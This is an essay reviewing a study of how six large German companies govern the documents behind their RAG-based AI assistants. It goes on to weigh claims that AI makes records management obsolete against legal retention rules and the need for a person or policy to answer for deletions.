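Friedrich, Akbari and Fürstenau's *Data Governance Practices for Generative AI Powered Organizational Knowledge Management Systems* (2026) examines how six companies in the DAX 40, the index of Germany's 40 biggest listed companies, look after the documents behind their AI assistants. Each company was building or running a system that used RAG on internal documents, such as a chatbot for customer support staff or Microsoft's Copilot.

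They held seven interviews of 28 to 61 minutes, mostly with the engineers and project leads who had built the systems, and read internal project documents. From these they identified 43 practices and merged similar ones into 17. The most common was checking documents by hand, which five of the six companies did before publication or before adding the documents to the system. Four restricted access to individual embeddings, and four logged questions and answers. Three had a procedure for approving documents before the system could use them, and two had made someone responsible for data quality.

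None of the 17 practices sets a retention period, sets a rule for destroying documents or marks replaced versions, though some of the manual checks may catch outdated documents. If these companies are typical, the people who build AI knowledge bases have reinvented appraisal and access control but not yet disposition.

The study can't show that any of the practices works. Friedrich and colleagues asked the interviewees which practices they thought contributed to success, and linked each practice to a kind of quality according to the effect they expected it to have. They didn't measure the systems' answers or compare the companies with others that lacked the practices. Four of the six systems were still prototypes, pilots or tests. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't quantify how effective a practice is, although their conclusion describes the practices as strengthening the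 systems' quality. To find out whether a practice improves an assistant's answers, someone would have to introduce it in some departments before others and compare the answers.

The study is more informative about cost. One financial company decided against organising its documents into a hierarchy because the expense seemed too high for the benefit. A manufacturer that was piloting Copilot couldn't tell which of its old project files contained protected data, and its management wanted no customer data in AI systems. Staff therefore couldn't use Copilot to search past projects, a task the interviewee thought it would do very well. Better classification might have let the company give Copilot access to most of those files. It planned to use Microsoft's software to sort them by sensitivity.

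### Is records management obsolete?

Markle (2026), in *Why AI Is forcing businesses to rethink information itself*, draws a more radical conclusion from what AI can read. He announces "the end of records management", arguing that organisations at last have technology that can understand their records as well as store them. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, Markle is chief operating officer of Itemize, which develops AI agents for finance work, so he has a commercial interest in the claim.

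There is a good argument for his view. Archivists and clerks invented filing plans because nobody could read everything. If software can read everything, it no longer matters much which folder a contract is in, and a company that trains staff to file correctly is probably wasting money. Software could also work out a document's class when someone asks about it, instead of years in advance.

But understanding a document doesn't give anyone the authority to keep or destroy it. A schedule approved by NARA must cover every US federal record, and an agency that deletes a record without one breaks the law, however well its software interpreted the contents. A company needs no such approval, but tax law may require it to keep a payslip that any reader would consider worthless. A capable model could also read the tax law and would probably apply it correctly. But if a court asks who decided to delete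 the payslips, the company will have to name a person or a policy, because software can't be held responsible for the decision.

Seagate, which sells storage, also challenges traditional retention. *Every decision to discard data is a decision about a future* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company wants businesses to rethink what data they discard. Destroying old files looks wasteful if AI might one day make any of them useful, but European law seldom accepts that as a reason to keep personal data.

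The argument from legal authority also has a limit, because people can grant authority in advance. NARA already lets each agency destroy transitory records once the agency decides it no longer needs them. A company could likewise adopt a policy of having software delete chat messages after 90 days if it classifies them as trivial. Nobody would look at the individual messages, but the director who approved the rule would be accountable if the software deleted the wrong ones.
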